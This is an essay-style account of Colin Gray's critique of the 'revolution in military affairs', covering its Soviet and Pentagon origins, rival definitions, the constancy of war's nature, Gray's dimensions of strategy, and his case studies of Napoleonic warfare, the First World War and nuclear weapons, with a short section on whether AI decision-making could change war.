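# Colin Gray's critique of the revolution in military affairs

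## The idea of a revolution in military affairs and Gray's position on it

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a radical change in the way armed forces fight. The phrase came into wide use in the United States in the 1990s, when many officers, officials and scholars believed that computers, sensors and precision weapons were causing one. Historians and strategists have argued since then about what counts as such a revolution, how many there have been, and how much a state gains by carrying one out.

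Colin S. Gray (1943–2020), a British-American strategist, spent years scrutinizing these claims, though he never denied that warfare sometimes changes radically. His last professorship was at the University of Reading. He also co-founded a defence think tank near Washington and advised the British and American governments. *Remembering Colin Gray*, by Heuser, Payne and colleagues, credits him with more than 30 books and 300 articles, and names Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian author of *On War*, as the greatest influence on his thinking.

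Gray developed the critique over a decade. *The Changing Nature of Warfare?* (1996), an article in the *Naval War College Review*, set out early reservations. *RMAs and the Dimensions of Strategy* followed in *Joint Force Quarterly* in the winter of 1997–98, and *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, a paper for the US Air War College, in January 2001. The main book, *Strategy for Chaos* (2002), tests the idea on Napoleonic warfare, the First World War and nuclear weapons. *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), a monograph for the US Army War College, gives Gray's most direct verdict on the concept.

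### Where the idea came from

Gray traces the idea of a revolution in military affairs to Soviet officers who developed the theory of "deep operations", fast mechanised thrusts far behind the enemy's front, between the world wars. Soviet doctrine incorporated a second revolution, in nuclear missiles, in the 1950s and early 1960s. By the 1970s Soviet writers were speculating about a third, in computers, which they called a military-technical revolution. It centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a system of sensors and long-range weapons able to find, track and destroy targets.

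The hardware behind these speculations was largely American. The United States had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and in the 1970s its Assault Breaker project aimed to hit Soviet armour deep behind the front with smart bomblets. Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) is the published version of a 1992 study for the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment. In its foreword, Andrew Marshall, who ran the office, recalls that the Americans were laying the groundwork while Soviet theorists did the thinking about where it would lead. The Soviets also seemed worried, so the office concluded that more American investment in such systems would be useful because it would worry them further.

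Andrew Krepinevich, the study's author, was then a military assistant on Marshall's staff, assigned to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right. The two men met on 24 January 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed whether they were watching a real break in military operations and how they would recognise a new "blitzkrieg". The ground war that followed lasted about 100 hours. Wirtz (2025) recalls in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that precision weapons disabled Iraqi command and control while satellite navigation guided American armour across a trackless desert. Many Americans took this as proof that the break was real.

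Krepinevich circulated the first assessment in July 1992 and finished a fuller one a year later. The term "military-technical revolution" then gave way to "revolution in military affairs", also a Soviet phrase, because too many readers had taken the older term to refer almost only to technology. Gray dates the public debate from 1993, when Marshall's office began circulating the concept. Historians of early modern Europe had been arguing about a "military revolution" in their own period, and their debate contributed to the American discussion.

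Gray doubted that the idea had succeeded on its merits. The Soviet threat had disappeared, leaving American strategic thinking without its central focus, and a theory in which technology drives change suited a culture inclined to look for technical causes. Wirtz adds that the RMA offered the prospect of wars with few casualties and low costs at a time when threats looked slight and successive administrations were cutting the forces. None of this is evidence against the idea, but it helps explain why so many people accepted it so quickly.

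From about 2001 the Defense Department pursued an information-led RMA under the name of "transformation". Gray observed that neither the attacks of 11 September 2001 nor a change of administration did much to weaken this commitment. By 2006 the American armed forces were reorganising themselves around the RMA concept, though scholars still disagreed about how to define it.

### Two definitions

The most widely used definition of a military revolution comes from Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer* (1994). A military revolution occurs when armed forces apply new technologies in a significant number of military systems and combine them with innovative operational concepts (ideas about how to fight) and organisational changes in a way that "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". The combination dramatically increases combat potential and effectiveness, often by "an order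 of magnitude or greater". Krepinevich counts four elements (technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation) and holds that each is necessary but none is sufficient.

Krepinevich considers a transition revolutionary when soldiers recognise, within some fairly short period, that the old measures of military strength no longer hold. The whole transition may still take decades, much as water cools gradually and then freezes at one particular temperature.

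Krepinevich finds perhaps ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, and the artillery revolution shows how the elements fit together. European armies had cannon in significant numbers by about the 1320s, yet for most of a century besieged towns still surrendered mainly because they ran out of supplies. Then gunmakers lengthened the barrels, which increased range and force. Cheaper iron cut the cost of a cannon by about a third, and a new way of preparing gunpowder made it stronger. Armies created siege trains to exploit the guns. From the 1420s onwards, cities fell to bombardment, and defenders had to leave their castles and fight in the open.

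Gray defines an RMA much more briefly, as "a radical change in the character or conduct of war". He deliberately left out technology, organisation and success because he thought every detail added to a definition gives a reasonable critic something more to object to. He had made the point more sharply in 2001, when he called Krepinevich's definition and a similar one from the Office of Net Assessment "egregiously specific". He argued that they violated Occam's principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs, because they assumed what historians had still to find out.

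If new technology is a necessary element of an RMA, then either Napoleon brought about no RMA or some new device mattered to his victories, and Gray found it hard to identify one. (In 1992, Krepinevich had written of a "Napoleonic revolution.") Even when an army clearly had new machines, that does not show how much they mattered. Germany could not have beaten France in 1940 as it did without modern machines, but Gray attributed the victory to better training, sounder doctrine and a great deal of luck.

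Krepinevich's requirement of a dramatic gain in effectiveness also causes a problem. An army may change its methods completely and fight no better, or fight better and still lose the war. His definition assumes that the change was worth making, and so excludes revolutions that failed. In a 1999 study for RAND, the American research organisation, Richard Hundley proposed a different test, that an RMA must make some core competency of a dominant power obsolete or irrelevant, create a new one, or both. Gray credited Hundley with setting a threshold but judged it too restrictive.

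Gray's brief definition leaves open how radical a change must be. He admitted that there is no acid test, so many changes could qualify. In 1997 he had remarked that the harder professional historians look at the past, the more RMAs appear, with specialists apt to discover one in whichever century they study. Unlike Krepinevich's definition, Gray's can hardly turn out to be wrong about a case, which makes it safe but not very informative. It may still be the better starting point for his question of what a radical change in warfare actually achieves, since it does not presume the answer.

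### War, warfare and two scales of revolution

Gray's argument depends on distinguishing war from warfare, and the nature of war from its character. War, in Gray's usage, is a relationship in which political units direct organised violence at each other for political motives. Warfare is the conduct of war. The nature of war is what makes something war, and its character is how people fight in a given time and place. Under these definitions, an RMA changes the character of war, sometimes drastically, but not its nature.

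Much of the RMA literature ignored the distinction between war's nature and its character. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that railways, telegraphs, ironclads and rifled weapons had transformed "the nature of warfare" in the nineteenth century. But he immediately explained the phrase as how armies organise, equip and employ their forces, which is what Gray means by character. They disagreed less on this point than their vocabulary suggests. Gray worried that loose wording encourages people to expect too much.

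A further distinction concerns scale. The historians Knox and Murray, in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, separate RMAs from something larger and rarer, which they call military revolutions. Vast social and political changes drive a military revolution, and governments can neither foresee nor control it. They list five: the creation of the modern state in the seventeenth century, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and the coming of nuclear weapons. RMAs are smaller affairs that military institutions direct on purpose, usually with great difficulty and ambiguous results. (Krepinevich's "military revolution" is therefore Knox and Murray's RMA, a trap for anyone who reads them side by side. He preferred the term partly because it carried no Soviet associations.)

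Gray adopted the distinction and suggested that the information revolution might belong on the list as a sixth. If computers are changing state and society as deeply as industrialisation did, the Pentagon had to respond, and a critic could challenge only the details of its response. Gray believed that this was the best way to understand transformation, and he did not oppose change in the American forces.

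### Between the enthusiasts and the sceptics

Admiral William Owens was among the most confident proponents of the revolution in military affairs. In 1996 he described an emerging "system of systems" that would connect American sensors to American weapons, and the title of his 2000 book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, reflected what he expected from it. He believed that within a battlefield 200 miles by 200, American forces would have near-perfect information in real time and could strike from long range at almost no risk to themselves. Gray called this "vainglorious nonsense" because it took no proper account of human emotion, accident, or an enemy with a will of its own.

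By 2006 Gray had softened his tone on technology. He thought that the sceptics had won the argument against people like Owens but had then taken their scepticism too far, and he included himself in that criticism. "Technology matters," he wrote, "even though it does not matter most." He still held that how soldiers use weapons matters more than the quality of the weapons, but he warned that high morale might not survive close combat with a better-armed enemy.

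Knox and Murray took a middle position. They accepted that RMAs happen and edited a volume of case studies of them, but insisted that these revolutions "always occur within the context of politics and strategy" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Why RMAs Still Matter*). Gray drew heavily on their work and reached a similar position.

Jeremy Black, a British military historian, was the most sceptical of the idea. In 1995 he objected that scholars have no agreed criteria for measuring military change or for deciding when it amounts to a revolution. Later, in *Rethinking Military History*, he concluded that military realities are too complex, and depend too much on what came before, for the search for revolutions to be useful. Gray found this argument cogent but did not fully accept it. Although he had conceded the point about criteria himself, he regarded it as common sense that the pace of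 change sometimes quickens and produces a new way of fighting. He also thought the claim that such changes make existing ways of fighting obsolete was too important, if true, to dismiss.

### An invention taken for a thing

In 2006 Gray concluded that the concept of an RMA makes sense on balance, provided that nobody takes it too seriously. He accepted occasional bursts of revolutionary change as a historical fact, but he distrusted the theory that a series of RMAs organises and drives strategic history. He thought the theory had some merit but relied too heavily on a single cause.

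Gray's main charge was reification, or treating an abstraction as an object. Theorists, some historians among them, had invented the RMA to describe change, but a large part of the American defence community had forgotten this or had never realised it. Once people think of an RMA as a thing, they can imagine acquiring one, and they expect the benefits to arrive with it. Gray had used nuclear arms as an example in 2001. People can photograph and count the weapons, but not "the nuclear revolution". Archival research therefore cannot prove one theory of RMAs true and another false. At most, a theory can be plausible and help to explain events.

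The charge proves less than it might seem to, since historians also invented the Industrial Revolution as a category, and it remains useful. The originators of the RMA debate were also not the worst offenders. Krepinevich called the suggestions in his 1992 study very tentative, and in 1995 Marshall wrote to Gray that the period resembled the early 1920s, with only the beginnings of the right ideas in place. Gray acknowledged this, and thought the trouble began when the concept came into general use and technology enthusiasts took it over. It is hard to say how many people made the mistake, because Gray gave no figures and relied on his own reading of a debate in which he took part.

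Gray also complained that the debate neglected strategy. In the past, he argued, armed forces had made revolutionary changes because they had a particular task to perform. American defence professionals spent the 1990s on the means and gave little useful thought to the purpose, so revolutionary change nearly became an end in itself. He thought the United States had a persistent shortage of strategy, not a dangerous inability to exploit computers, and that a revolution in fighting would not make up for that shortage. By his reckoning, Germany had one of the two finest armies of the twentieth century in each world war, yet it lost both wars.

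Gray supports these reservations with three arguments. The first is that war and strategy, which he divides into 17 dimensions, keep the same nature however much the fighting changes. The second is that only combat can confirm a revolution, and even combat often leaves the matter in doubt. The third is that the enemy sooner or later finds a way to counter it.

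## Why Gray holds that war and strategy keep the same nature

Several prominent writers on the revolution in military affairs thought it might change war itself as well as the way people fight. In 1994 the analyst Michael Mazarr described a transformation "in the nature and conduct of warfare". In 1999 Andrew Marshall wrote that "the nature and purpose of war itself may change". Gray cited both remarks in 2001 and argued that the nature of war could not change.

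### The argument from definition

Gray's argument starts from his definition of war as organised violence for political ends. He uses "political" broadly, borrowing the political scientist Harold Lasswell's description of politics as who gets what, when and how, and he accepts dynastic, religious and material aims, and even honour, as reasons of policy. Diplomacy, economic pressure and subversion can serve the same aims, but they are not war because they don't involve organised violence. Violence with no political purpose is crime or sport, though Gray admits that the boundaries are not always clear.

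An activity that lost either its violence or its political purpose would therefore no longer be war. Gray compares a change in war's nature to a dog becoming a cat. War's character can change radically, and war could even die out, but its nature cannot change.

Put this way, the argument is true by definition, and anyone who defines the nature of war differently can reject it. Jeffrey Cooper, one of the few RMA theorists whom Gray credited with separating war's nature from its conduct, defined war's nature by who fights and what they fight over. On that definition, it changes whenever new kinds of combatants or new aims appear. Gray noted in *How Has War Changed Since the End of the Cold War?* (2005) that Clausewitz himself gave war two natures, a permanent "objective" one and a "subjective" one that changes often. Because it changes, the subjective nature is much the same as what Gray calls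 character.

Gray expected someone to accuse him of "trivializing circularity". He replied that nothing in his definition guarantees that war will always exist. People could conceivably give up organised violence for political ends in practice, in law and in morality. He thought this unlikely in the twenty-first century, and called that an empirical judgement.

This answers one version of the charge, since Gray does not make war permanent by definition. But his claim about war's nature is still definitional, and his added claim that war will persist needs its own evidence. In 2005 he combined the two claims when he called the constancy of war's nature a "logical and empirical point". Yet in a 1999 essay he had dismissed as a tautology the scholar Emanuel Adler's proposal to build peace by building "security communities".

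Gray thought the definition worth defending because talk of a new nature of war might encourage belief in a world beyond war. But the definition gave him little help against Admiral Owens. Gray conceded that Owens's vision of a transparent battlefield did not strictly challenge his own definition of war's nature, since a war without fog would still be organised violence for political ends.

Gray's objections to that vision are therefore separate claims that nobody can remove certain things from war, such as human emotion and the enemy's will. By 2005 he was treating fog as a permanent feature of war, along with friction (Clausewitz's word for the accidents and errors that make simple things difficult) and the danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance that Clausewitz had listed. Gray's case against the enthusiasts rests mainly on these claims, which, unlike the definition, can be tested against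 evidence.

### Why Gray expected war to persist

Gray based this forecast on human motives. Thucydides, the Greek historian of the Peloponnesian War, attributed war to fear, honour and interest, and Gray thought that eighty years of modern research on the causes of war had not improved on him. People had hoped that TNT, machine guns, bombers, nuclear weapons and the internet would each end war. Nuclear weapons did make governments more cautious, but none of these inventions removed the willingness to fight. Citizen soldiers endured the butchery of Greek phalanx battles for a couple of hours at a time and that of the First World War for more than four years.

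These motives fit almost any war and are also present in peacetime, so they cannot by themselves explain why some regions and decades are peaceful. Gray partly accepted this objection. He endorsed the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that an explanation of war must combine human behaviour, the internal politics of states and the lack of any authority above states.

Gray also made testable forecasts. In 2005 he agreed that most of Europe had lost its taste for war, but predicted that the taboo would disappear once serious insecurity returned. He rejected a claim by Steven Metz and Raymond Millen that decisive war between major states was heading for "history's dustbin", arguing that American predominance had only suppressed such wars for a time. Heuser and colleagues recall that in 1999 he expected a resurgent Russia to threaten Ukraine and the Baltic states. Russia's full-scale invasion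 of Ukraine in 2022 supports his forecasts, though it cannot show that war is permanent.

Thomas Mahnken and Bradley Potter, in the same collection, warn that Gray's belief in a constant human nature put him at risk of overlooking real breaks with the past. They add that he often relied on brief case studies chosen to support his argument.

### The dimensions of strategy

Gray holds that strategy keeps the same structure too, and this matters more for his critique of RMAs than the definition of war does. He finds 17 dimensions in every conflict: people; society; culture; politics; ethics; economics and logistics; organisation; military administration; information and intelligence; theory and doctrine; technology; military operations; command; geography; friction and chance; the adversary; and time. Their details change constantly, but he thinks each played a part in the Peloponnesian War,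 the Punic Wars and the Crusades. The number is a matter of convenience, as Clausewitz had five elements and the historian Michael Howard four.

Strength in one dimension can make up for some weakness in another. As the German army's equipment deteriorated on the Eastern Front, fighting spirit and ideology partly compensated. But each dimension has a minimum level of competitive performance, and a side that falls below it loses, however well it does in the others. Poor operational information allowed the Germans to surprise the French and British in both 1914 and 1940, and the Allies recovered only the first time.

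This is why Gray doubted that an RMA could achieve as much as its supporters expected. Krepinevich's four elements of a military revolution cover only a few of Gray's 17 dimensions of strategy. Gray compared the American approach to fitting a car with twin turbochargers while neglecting the brakes, the tyres and the driver.

The American war in Vietnam shows how a force with far better technology can fail because of its political direction. The United States had much greater firepower than North Vietnam and new air-mobile forces, which used helicopters to carry troops into battle. Even if it had also had the near-perfect information that Owens later promised, North Vietnamese troops and supplies would still have come south through Laos, because Washington did not allow its commander, General William Westmoreland, to send an army there to stop them.

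Gray thought the Americans had no chance of winning unless they closed that route. Other dimensions made the failure of policy worse. The frontier was long and rugged, and the North Vietnamese army could win without defeating the Americans in battle if it kept fighting until political support for the war ran out in the United States. The example rests on a counterfactual, since nobody knows whether an advance into Laos would have worked.

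Hitler's order to halt the German tanks outside Dunkirk, from 24 to 26 May 1940, is a similar example involving command. It gave the British time to form a defensible perimeter around the port and escape by sea. Gray attributes the order mainly to Hitler's willingness to let the air force finish the job and to a wish to save the tanks for the rest of the campaign. He thought better information would have calmed some German anxieties but not prevented the mistake.

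Gray never said where the minimum in each dimension lies, so an analyst can identify the fatal weakness only after the defeat, and can find a plausible one in almost any defeat. Gray also allowed exceptions for genius, folly and luck "on a heroic scale". The dimensions are therefore more useful as a checklist for planners than as a way to predict who will win. Frank Hoffman, a former Pentagon analyst who contributed to the collection by Heuser and colleagues, valued them in roughly this way, as a reminder to consider the "whole house" of strategy.

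### Germany's two defeats

Germany is Gray's main evidence that skill in fighting cannot make up for failure everywhere else. He wrote that in both world wars Germany was second to none at fighting but "awesomely incompetent in waging war". In 1914 and 1941, it planned for a quick victory and had no second plan when the first one failed.

Gray gives the most detail on the invasion of the Soviet Union. German army intelligence estimated the Red Army at about 240 divisions in June 1941. By Gray's count it had the equivalent of 281 on 1 July, 581 by February 1943 and 603 by December 1943. German policy had forbidden deep aerial reconnaissance and spying inside the country, so the army also had no idea how many armaments factories the Soviets were moving to the Urals and beyond. Gray also blamed politics, and thought it plausible that Germany could have won in the east if the Nazi leadership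 had not turned the war into a struggle for racial survival.

Germany's enemies also had far more people and industry, which might explain both defeats without the other dimensions. Gray accepted that this imbalance was critical but denied that it was enough, because Germany's enemies still had to learn to fight a modern war competently. He also admitted that it is easy to overexplain the defeat of 1945, since either bad strategy or bad logistics and intelligence would have been sufficient. Because so many things went wrong at once, the two wars are good evidence that a superb army can lose but much weaker evidence for a minimum level in any particular dimension.

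### The contexts of warfare

In 2006 Gray emphasized six contexts of warfare. These are the circumstances that give rise to warfare and give it meaning, whereas the dimensions are the working parts of strategy. Technology and geography appear in both lists.

| Context | What it covers | An example from Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Political | The struggle for relative power that leads to war | Nazi Germany's determination to fight in the 1930s |
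| Strategic | The tasks that policy gives to armed forces | America's need in the Cold War to deter attacks on allies an ocean away |
| Social-cultural | Beliefs about when and how it is right to fight | US aircraft freely attacked Germans fleeing Normandy in 1944, but Washington restrained similar attacks on Iraqis leaving Kuwait in 1991 |
| Economic | The wealth and resources behind armed forces | China's rapid growth, which gives it the means to improve its forces |
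| Technological | The machines and know-how available | The main powers of the Second World War built different air and tank forces from similar technology |
| Geographical | Where people fight and where states lie | Since 1900 war has spread under the sea and into the air, space and cyberspace |

Gray ranks the political context first because there is no war without a political quarrel, whatever weapons exist. Policy also decides what armed forces must prepare to do. In the 1930s, French, British and American observers would have benefited from a better understanding of Germany's Panzer (armoured) divisions and dive bombers, but they would have benefited more from understanding its government. In Gray's view, the problem was Hitler, who wanted war almost regardless of how it was fought, and not the Panzer division. He cites the semi-official German history of the war, which concludes that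 by November 1937 Hitler was no longer merely risking war but pursuing "a war policy".

Gray accepted that a government may occasionally choose war because it trusts a new weapon, but he thought the will to fight nearly always comes first. This helps explain why the Second World War began, but it explains less about why France fell so quickly, because the Panzer divisions mattered a good deal in that defeat. If Gray was right, anyone trying to anticipate the next revolution in warfare should begin with the political disputes that might give states a reason to attempt one.

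### Gray's correction on technology

In 2006 Gray admitted that he and other sceptics had given technology too little weight, which is easy to do when there are so many dimensions and contexts to consider. He cited *Weapons for Strategic Effect* and *Strategy for Chaos* as examples from his own work.

The first of those works was more balanced than this confession suggests. In it, Gray described a "compensatable range" within which training, leadership, numbers or terrain can make up for inferior equipment. The Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with slightly inferior equipment because it had an effective air defence system, fought over friendly territory and needed only to avoid defeat. Outside that range, inferior equipment is very hard to make up for. Germany and the United States, for example, both entered the Second World War with unreliable torpedoes, and submarine crews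 could do little when their torpedoes failed to explode.

Technology has a minimum level like every other dimension, and Gray's correction was mostly about emphasis. He added in 2006 that the minimum matters more to some services than to others. Sailors and aircrews depend on their ships and aircraft to stay alive, whereas soldiers often have other ways to cope. But he warned that poorly equipped soldiers have to rely on heroes, and that an army can run out of them.

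### Keegan's objection

In a book on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British military historian John Keegan wrote that the classical theory of war holds only for the advanced Western countries that produced it, and fails above all in artificial ex-colonial states under tyrants. He was criticizing Clausewitz's "trinity" of passion, chance and reason, which Clausewitz linked mainly to the people, the army and the government. Iraq's regular forces had put up little effective resistance, and Keegan inferred that its people lacked the will to fight that the theory predicts.

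Gray replied that this opinion would have surprised Mao Zedong, who admired Clausewitz and used his theory. He also argued that Keegan had misread the trinity, which allows almost any mixture of passion, chance and reason, including one in which popular passion is weak. Mao's example shows that the theory can be useful outside the West, though not that it describes every war there. The second reply works against Keegan, but a theory that allows so many mixtures is very hard to refute and gives little idea of what to expect in a particular war.

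Keegan had made a deeper objection in an earlier book, *A History of Warfare*. According to a review in *Book Reviews*, he held that war is not a continuation of politics at all and need not be part of human society. This directly challenges Gray's definition, which can cover wars of religion or honour only by counting those motives as political. The more motives Gray includes, the less it means to call war political. Gray kept up the dispute for years, and a chapter of his *Perspectives on Strategy* criticises the "cultural turn" in the study of war and Keegan as one of its founders, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2013).

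The sociologist Martin Shaw (2002), in *Review of Gray, Modern Strategy*, called Gray's view of Clausewitz's relevance complacent and one-sided, above all because it neglected the victims of today's wars. Shaw identifies an omission from the constancy argument but does not contradict it. Gray includes ethics among his 17 dimensions of strategy, but he treats it chiefly as a factor in whether a strategy succeeds.

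### Whether machines that decide would change war's nature

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London (not Keith Payne, who worked with Gray), believes that artificial intelligence will change the nature of war. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, he describes strategy as a set of conscious and unconscious behaviours that humans evolved, with roots in their primate ancestry. Earlier inventions gave people new weapons to think about. Payne suggests in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, that even nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI, because they did not change the psychology of strategy. AI can make decisions as well as process information, so it could make choices about violence without human motives. Payne expects the largest effects from artificial general intelligence, which would not share the evolutionary history that shaped human judgement.

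Payne and Gray mean different things by "nature". According to a review from Air University Press, Payne sees the enduring nature of war in the way groups purposefully use violence, which is close to Gray's definition. Payne argues that AI would transform the psychology behind decisions to use violence. But a government that let a machine choose targets, or even plan a whole campaign, would still be using organised violence for political ends, so Payne's argument does not contradict Gray's definitional claim.

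Letting machines decide when to escalate and when to stop would be more of a threat to Gray's empirical claims. He expected war to persist because people go on feeling fear, seeking honour and pursuing their interests, the motives Thucydides described, and he called human beings the most constant element in strategic history. If machines without fear or pride made those decisions, Thucydides would be a much less reliable guide to how a war would unfold.

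A machine that fought for its own aims would be a harder case. Gray's followers could count it as a political actor and its conflicts as wars, or they could say that its violence was no longer war. Either answer would preserve the definition, but only by deciding what "political actor" or "war" means.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine that cites Gray takes a middle position. It accepts that the AI systems available when it appeared do not disturb the trinity of passion, chance and policy, and considers artificial general intelligence separately. The practical question is how much of the decision humans keep. Payne proposes combining human and artificial intelligence so that human motives continue to guide the choices, according to an NDU Press review (2019) that calls his book highly speculative. If that worked, it would also preserve the motives on which Gray's forecast depends.

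## How a military revolution is recognised

If war can change only in character, someone still has to judge when it has changed enough to count as a revolution. People who live through such changes are not reliable judges. Goyne (2003), in *A Review*, quotes the military historian Cyril Falls, who warned about fifty years earlier that observers constantly describe the warfare of their own age as a revolutionary break. Falls thought that methods of warfare had, on the whole, progressed continuously and fairly evenly. Gray did not go that far, but he wanted a way to study supposed revolutions without assuming that the label was correct.

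### The method of *Strategy for Chaos*

The book treats an RMA as strategic behaviour. A state carries one out to use force for political ends, against an opponent who is trying to stop it. Gray remarked in 2006 that even the book's less friendly reviewers had not contested this argument. This approach lets a historian study a case without first proving that a revolution took place. The armies of 1917–18 behaved strategically, whether or not they carried out an RMA, so a historian can ask how each exploited its strengths and made up for its weaknesses, and whether its fighting served its government's purposes.

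In all three case studies, Gray takes the candidate revolution through a nine-step RMA life cycle and then examines it as strategic behaviour. The cycle starts with preparation, when the raw materials of the revolution accumulate, and continues past the first use of the new methods to the enemy's response and the innovator's answer to it.

The life cycle depends on hindsight. In *Case Study II*, the book's chapter on the First World War, Gray concedes that nobody fought the campaigns of 1914–16 to prepare for a revolution in 1917–18, and he calls reading them that way a conceit of the retrospective historian. A general in 1915 could not have known that he was at the first step. People can use the life cycle to put a known change in order, but not to recognise that they are in the middle of one.

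### Napoleon's armies

The Napoleonic revolution comes closest to being one man's achievement. Gray saw it mainly as the inspired command of an army that was almost ready-made when Napoleon took it over. Napoleon's characteristic manoeuvre was to march around the enemy and threaten their rear, and until 1809 his way of fighting could destroy whole armies. His repeated victories made the change obvious to his opponents, who eventually learned enough about modern war to defeat him with superior numbers.

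The new methods had limits. Napoleon never solved how to command huge armies whose parts marched and fought far apart. In Russia in 1812, his animal-drawn supply trains could not keep up with the advance he had planned. Gray also argued that success in the field could not make up for Napoleon's "strategic lunacy", a phrase Gray borrowed.

By 2006 Gray doubted how much the new methods explained even the French victories. He gave more weight to French numbers and morale, Napoleon's skill in directing campaigns, and the demoralisation of his enemies before the fighting began. If Gray was right, even an unbroken run of victories is weak evidence of a new way of war.

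### The artillery war of 1914–18

Gray describes the methods of the armies of 1914 as Napoleonic with an industrial base. Gunners aimed field guns directly at infantry they could see. Their own infantry then advanced in waves or columns, and cavalry waited to turn a retreat into a rout. French regiments opened the attack in Lorraine that August behind bands and unfurled flags.

From the spring of 1917, the armies on the Western Front increasingly used indirect artillery fire, aimed at targets out of the gunners' sight, so that small infantry teams with mixed weapons could seize and hold one limited part of the enemy's fortified zone at a time. Gray considered the tanks and aircraft of 1918 merely useful.

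Little of the hardware was wholly new. 1914-1918-online's *Military Developments of World War I* traces it to two waves of invention between 1830 and 1910. The first wave produced breech-loading rifled weapons, and the second produced smokeless powder, repeating rifles, machine guns, quick-firing artillery and the internal combustion engine. This partly supports Falls's view, because the inventions arrived over eighty years. But the armies needed only about three years of trial and error to work out how to use them. In *Introduction*, Philpott and Boff write that the French, German and British armies adapted differently because their military cultures differed, but all changed rapidly.

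Gray calls the idea of a First World War revolution in military affairs an invention of scholars looking back. Gray thought that even in 1980 people would have been startled to hear that the art of war had never evolved faster than in 1914–18, though most specialists agreed by the time he wrote. Jonathan Bailey, an artilleryman and historian, did the most to apply this label to the war. He argued that planning based on indirect fire was the most significant development in the history of war, and that tanks, air power and computers have only added to it. The historian Williamson Murray observed that scholars with the documents and unlimited time had taken seventy years to make sense of these battlefields, so nobody should be surprised that the generals found it difficult.

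Between the wars most of the major powers, impressed by tanks and aircraft, abandoned the artillery methods they had lost so many lives developing. Gray thought that the British recovered these methods only by 1944 and that the Germans never came close to doing so. An army can therefore carry out a revolution and afterwards fail to see which part of it mattered.

The new methods enabled armies to take and hold fortified ground, but not to exploit success. Even the British and German armies, the most modern in 1918, lacked the vehicles to turn a breakthrough into a rapid advance, and their commanders could not follow or direct a battle as it happened. Gray judged that the two sides were by then about equally skilful, so the Allies' greater resources gave them the advantage. He also stressed logistics. Sir Eric Geddes reorganised transport behind the British front in the winter of 1916 and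 the following spring, which later enabled the army to launch one heavily supplied offensive after another.

This account of 1918 is hard to reconcile with Gray's remarks elsewhere. In *Strategy for Chaos* he criticised historians who praise German tactics and then blame everything else for the defeat, and insisted that armies with reliable tactical success win wars. Yet Germany's two defeats are his main evidence that a superior army can lose through failures in other areas. If the Allies fought as well as the Germans by 1918, the first of those defeats gives him little support.

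### The atomic bomb

As soon as the Second World War ended, many people believed that the atomic bomb had revolutionised war. Bernard Brodie, whom Gray considered the greatest American strategic thinker of the nuclear era, published *The Absolute Weapon* with several colleagues in 1946. He argued in it that armed forces had until then existed chiefly to win wars but would now have to exist chiefly to avert them.

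Working out a strategy for nuclear weapons took longer. American officials gradually accepted the theory of stable nuclear deterrence during the 1950s, and it then dominated US defence policy for nearly forty years. But Gray suspected in 2001 that it might have been "thoroughly misconceived", because it treated the risk of war as an engineering problem and left out politics and human emotion. More than half a century after Hiroshima, strategists still disagreed about what the nuclear revolution meant.

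The achievements of the nuclear revolution were also hard to measure. Around 1910 a warship could strike a target about 10 miles away, and by 1960 a submarine with Polaris missiles could strike one about 1,200 miles away. Gray doubted that this had made navies much more powerful, since they faced mutual deterrence and competition from land-based aircraft and missiles. Nuclear weapons were so destructive that governments found little use for them beyond deterrence, and American strategists looked for ways to fight limited wars instead. Gray also thought that the nuclear revolution explained little about the Soviet collapse.

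All three cases overlap with upheavals on Knox and Murray's list of military revolutions. They are therefore important, but they are not very demanding tests of whether people can recognise a military revolution. A reform that looked revolutionary at the time and then came to nothing would have shown more about how people mistake reforms for revolutions.

### The audit of war

Gray argues that nobody can be certain a revolution has taken place until an army has demonstrated it in battle, "and possibly not even then". In the findings of the 2006 monograph, he makes the bolder claim that only the "audit of war", meaning actual combat, reveals a revolution at all, and not always reliably.

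Gray gives two reasons. The first is that military capability develops gradually, and nobody can assess it with much confidence before it is used against a real enemy. The second is that so many things affect the outcome of a war that it is often unclear why one side won.

The German offensive of March 1918, code-named Michael, shows how success in battle can make new tactics look more effective than they are. German infantry attacked with relatively new tactics and made impressive initial gains, but the British defended incompetently, and thick ground fog confused and panicked them.

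Gray attributed much of the German success in May 1940 to extraordinary incompetence in the French high command, and he also credited some infantry units that fought very well in an old-fashioned way. He held this view even though the campaign looks like better evidence for a new way of war, since the French and British had slightly more men and, on balance, slightly better equipment than the Germans.

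Victory can mislead the winner too. In Gray's view, German planners before 1914 credited too much of their nineteenth-century success to Prussian method and too little to luck and their enemies' mistakes. They repeated the error in 1940–41 while preparing to invade the Soviet Union.

It is hard to judge how much of a victory to attribute to the enemy's mistakes. Fast armoured attacks are meant to confuse the other side's commanders, so the German method may have caused some of what looks like French incompetence in 1940. Gray does not separate the French army's own failings from the effects of that method. The fog that helped the German attack in March 1918 is a simpler case, because the Germans did not cause it.

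In the Gulf Wars of 1991 and 2003, the American-led coalitions had so many advantages that nobody can tell from the results how much any one of them mattered. Gray called both victories "hugely overdetermined". The Iraqis made serious mistakes, and he thought training and tactical skill had counted for far more in 1991 than information technology. He left open whether the 1991 war was the last of the industrial age or the first of the information age.

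Knox and Murray proposed that a war against a "significantly backward opponent" would demonstrate an RMA. Gray saw some merit in this, but replied that almost any moderately competent army can beat such an opponent, so the victory proves little about the new way of fighting. A convincing test would need two sides alike in nearly everything except their methods, which seldom happens in real wars.

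### The problem of circular definitions

Gray noticed that his argument risked becoming circular. People can be certain of an RMA only when a revolutionary way of fighting succeeds in battle, yet new ways of fighting do not always succeed. The problem is worst for definitions that, like Krepinevich's, require a dramatic gain in effectiveness.

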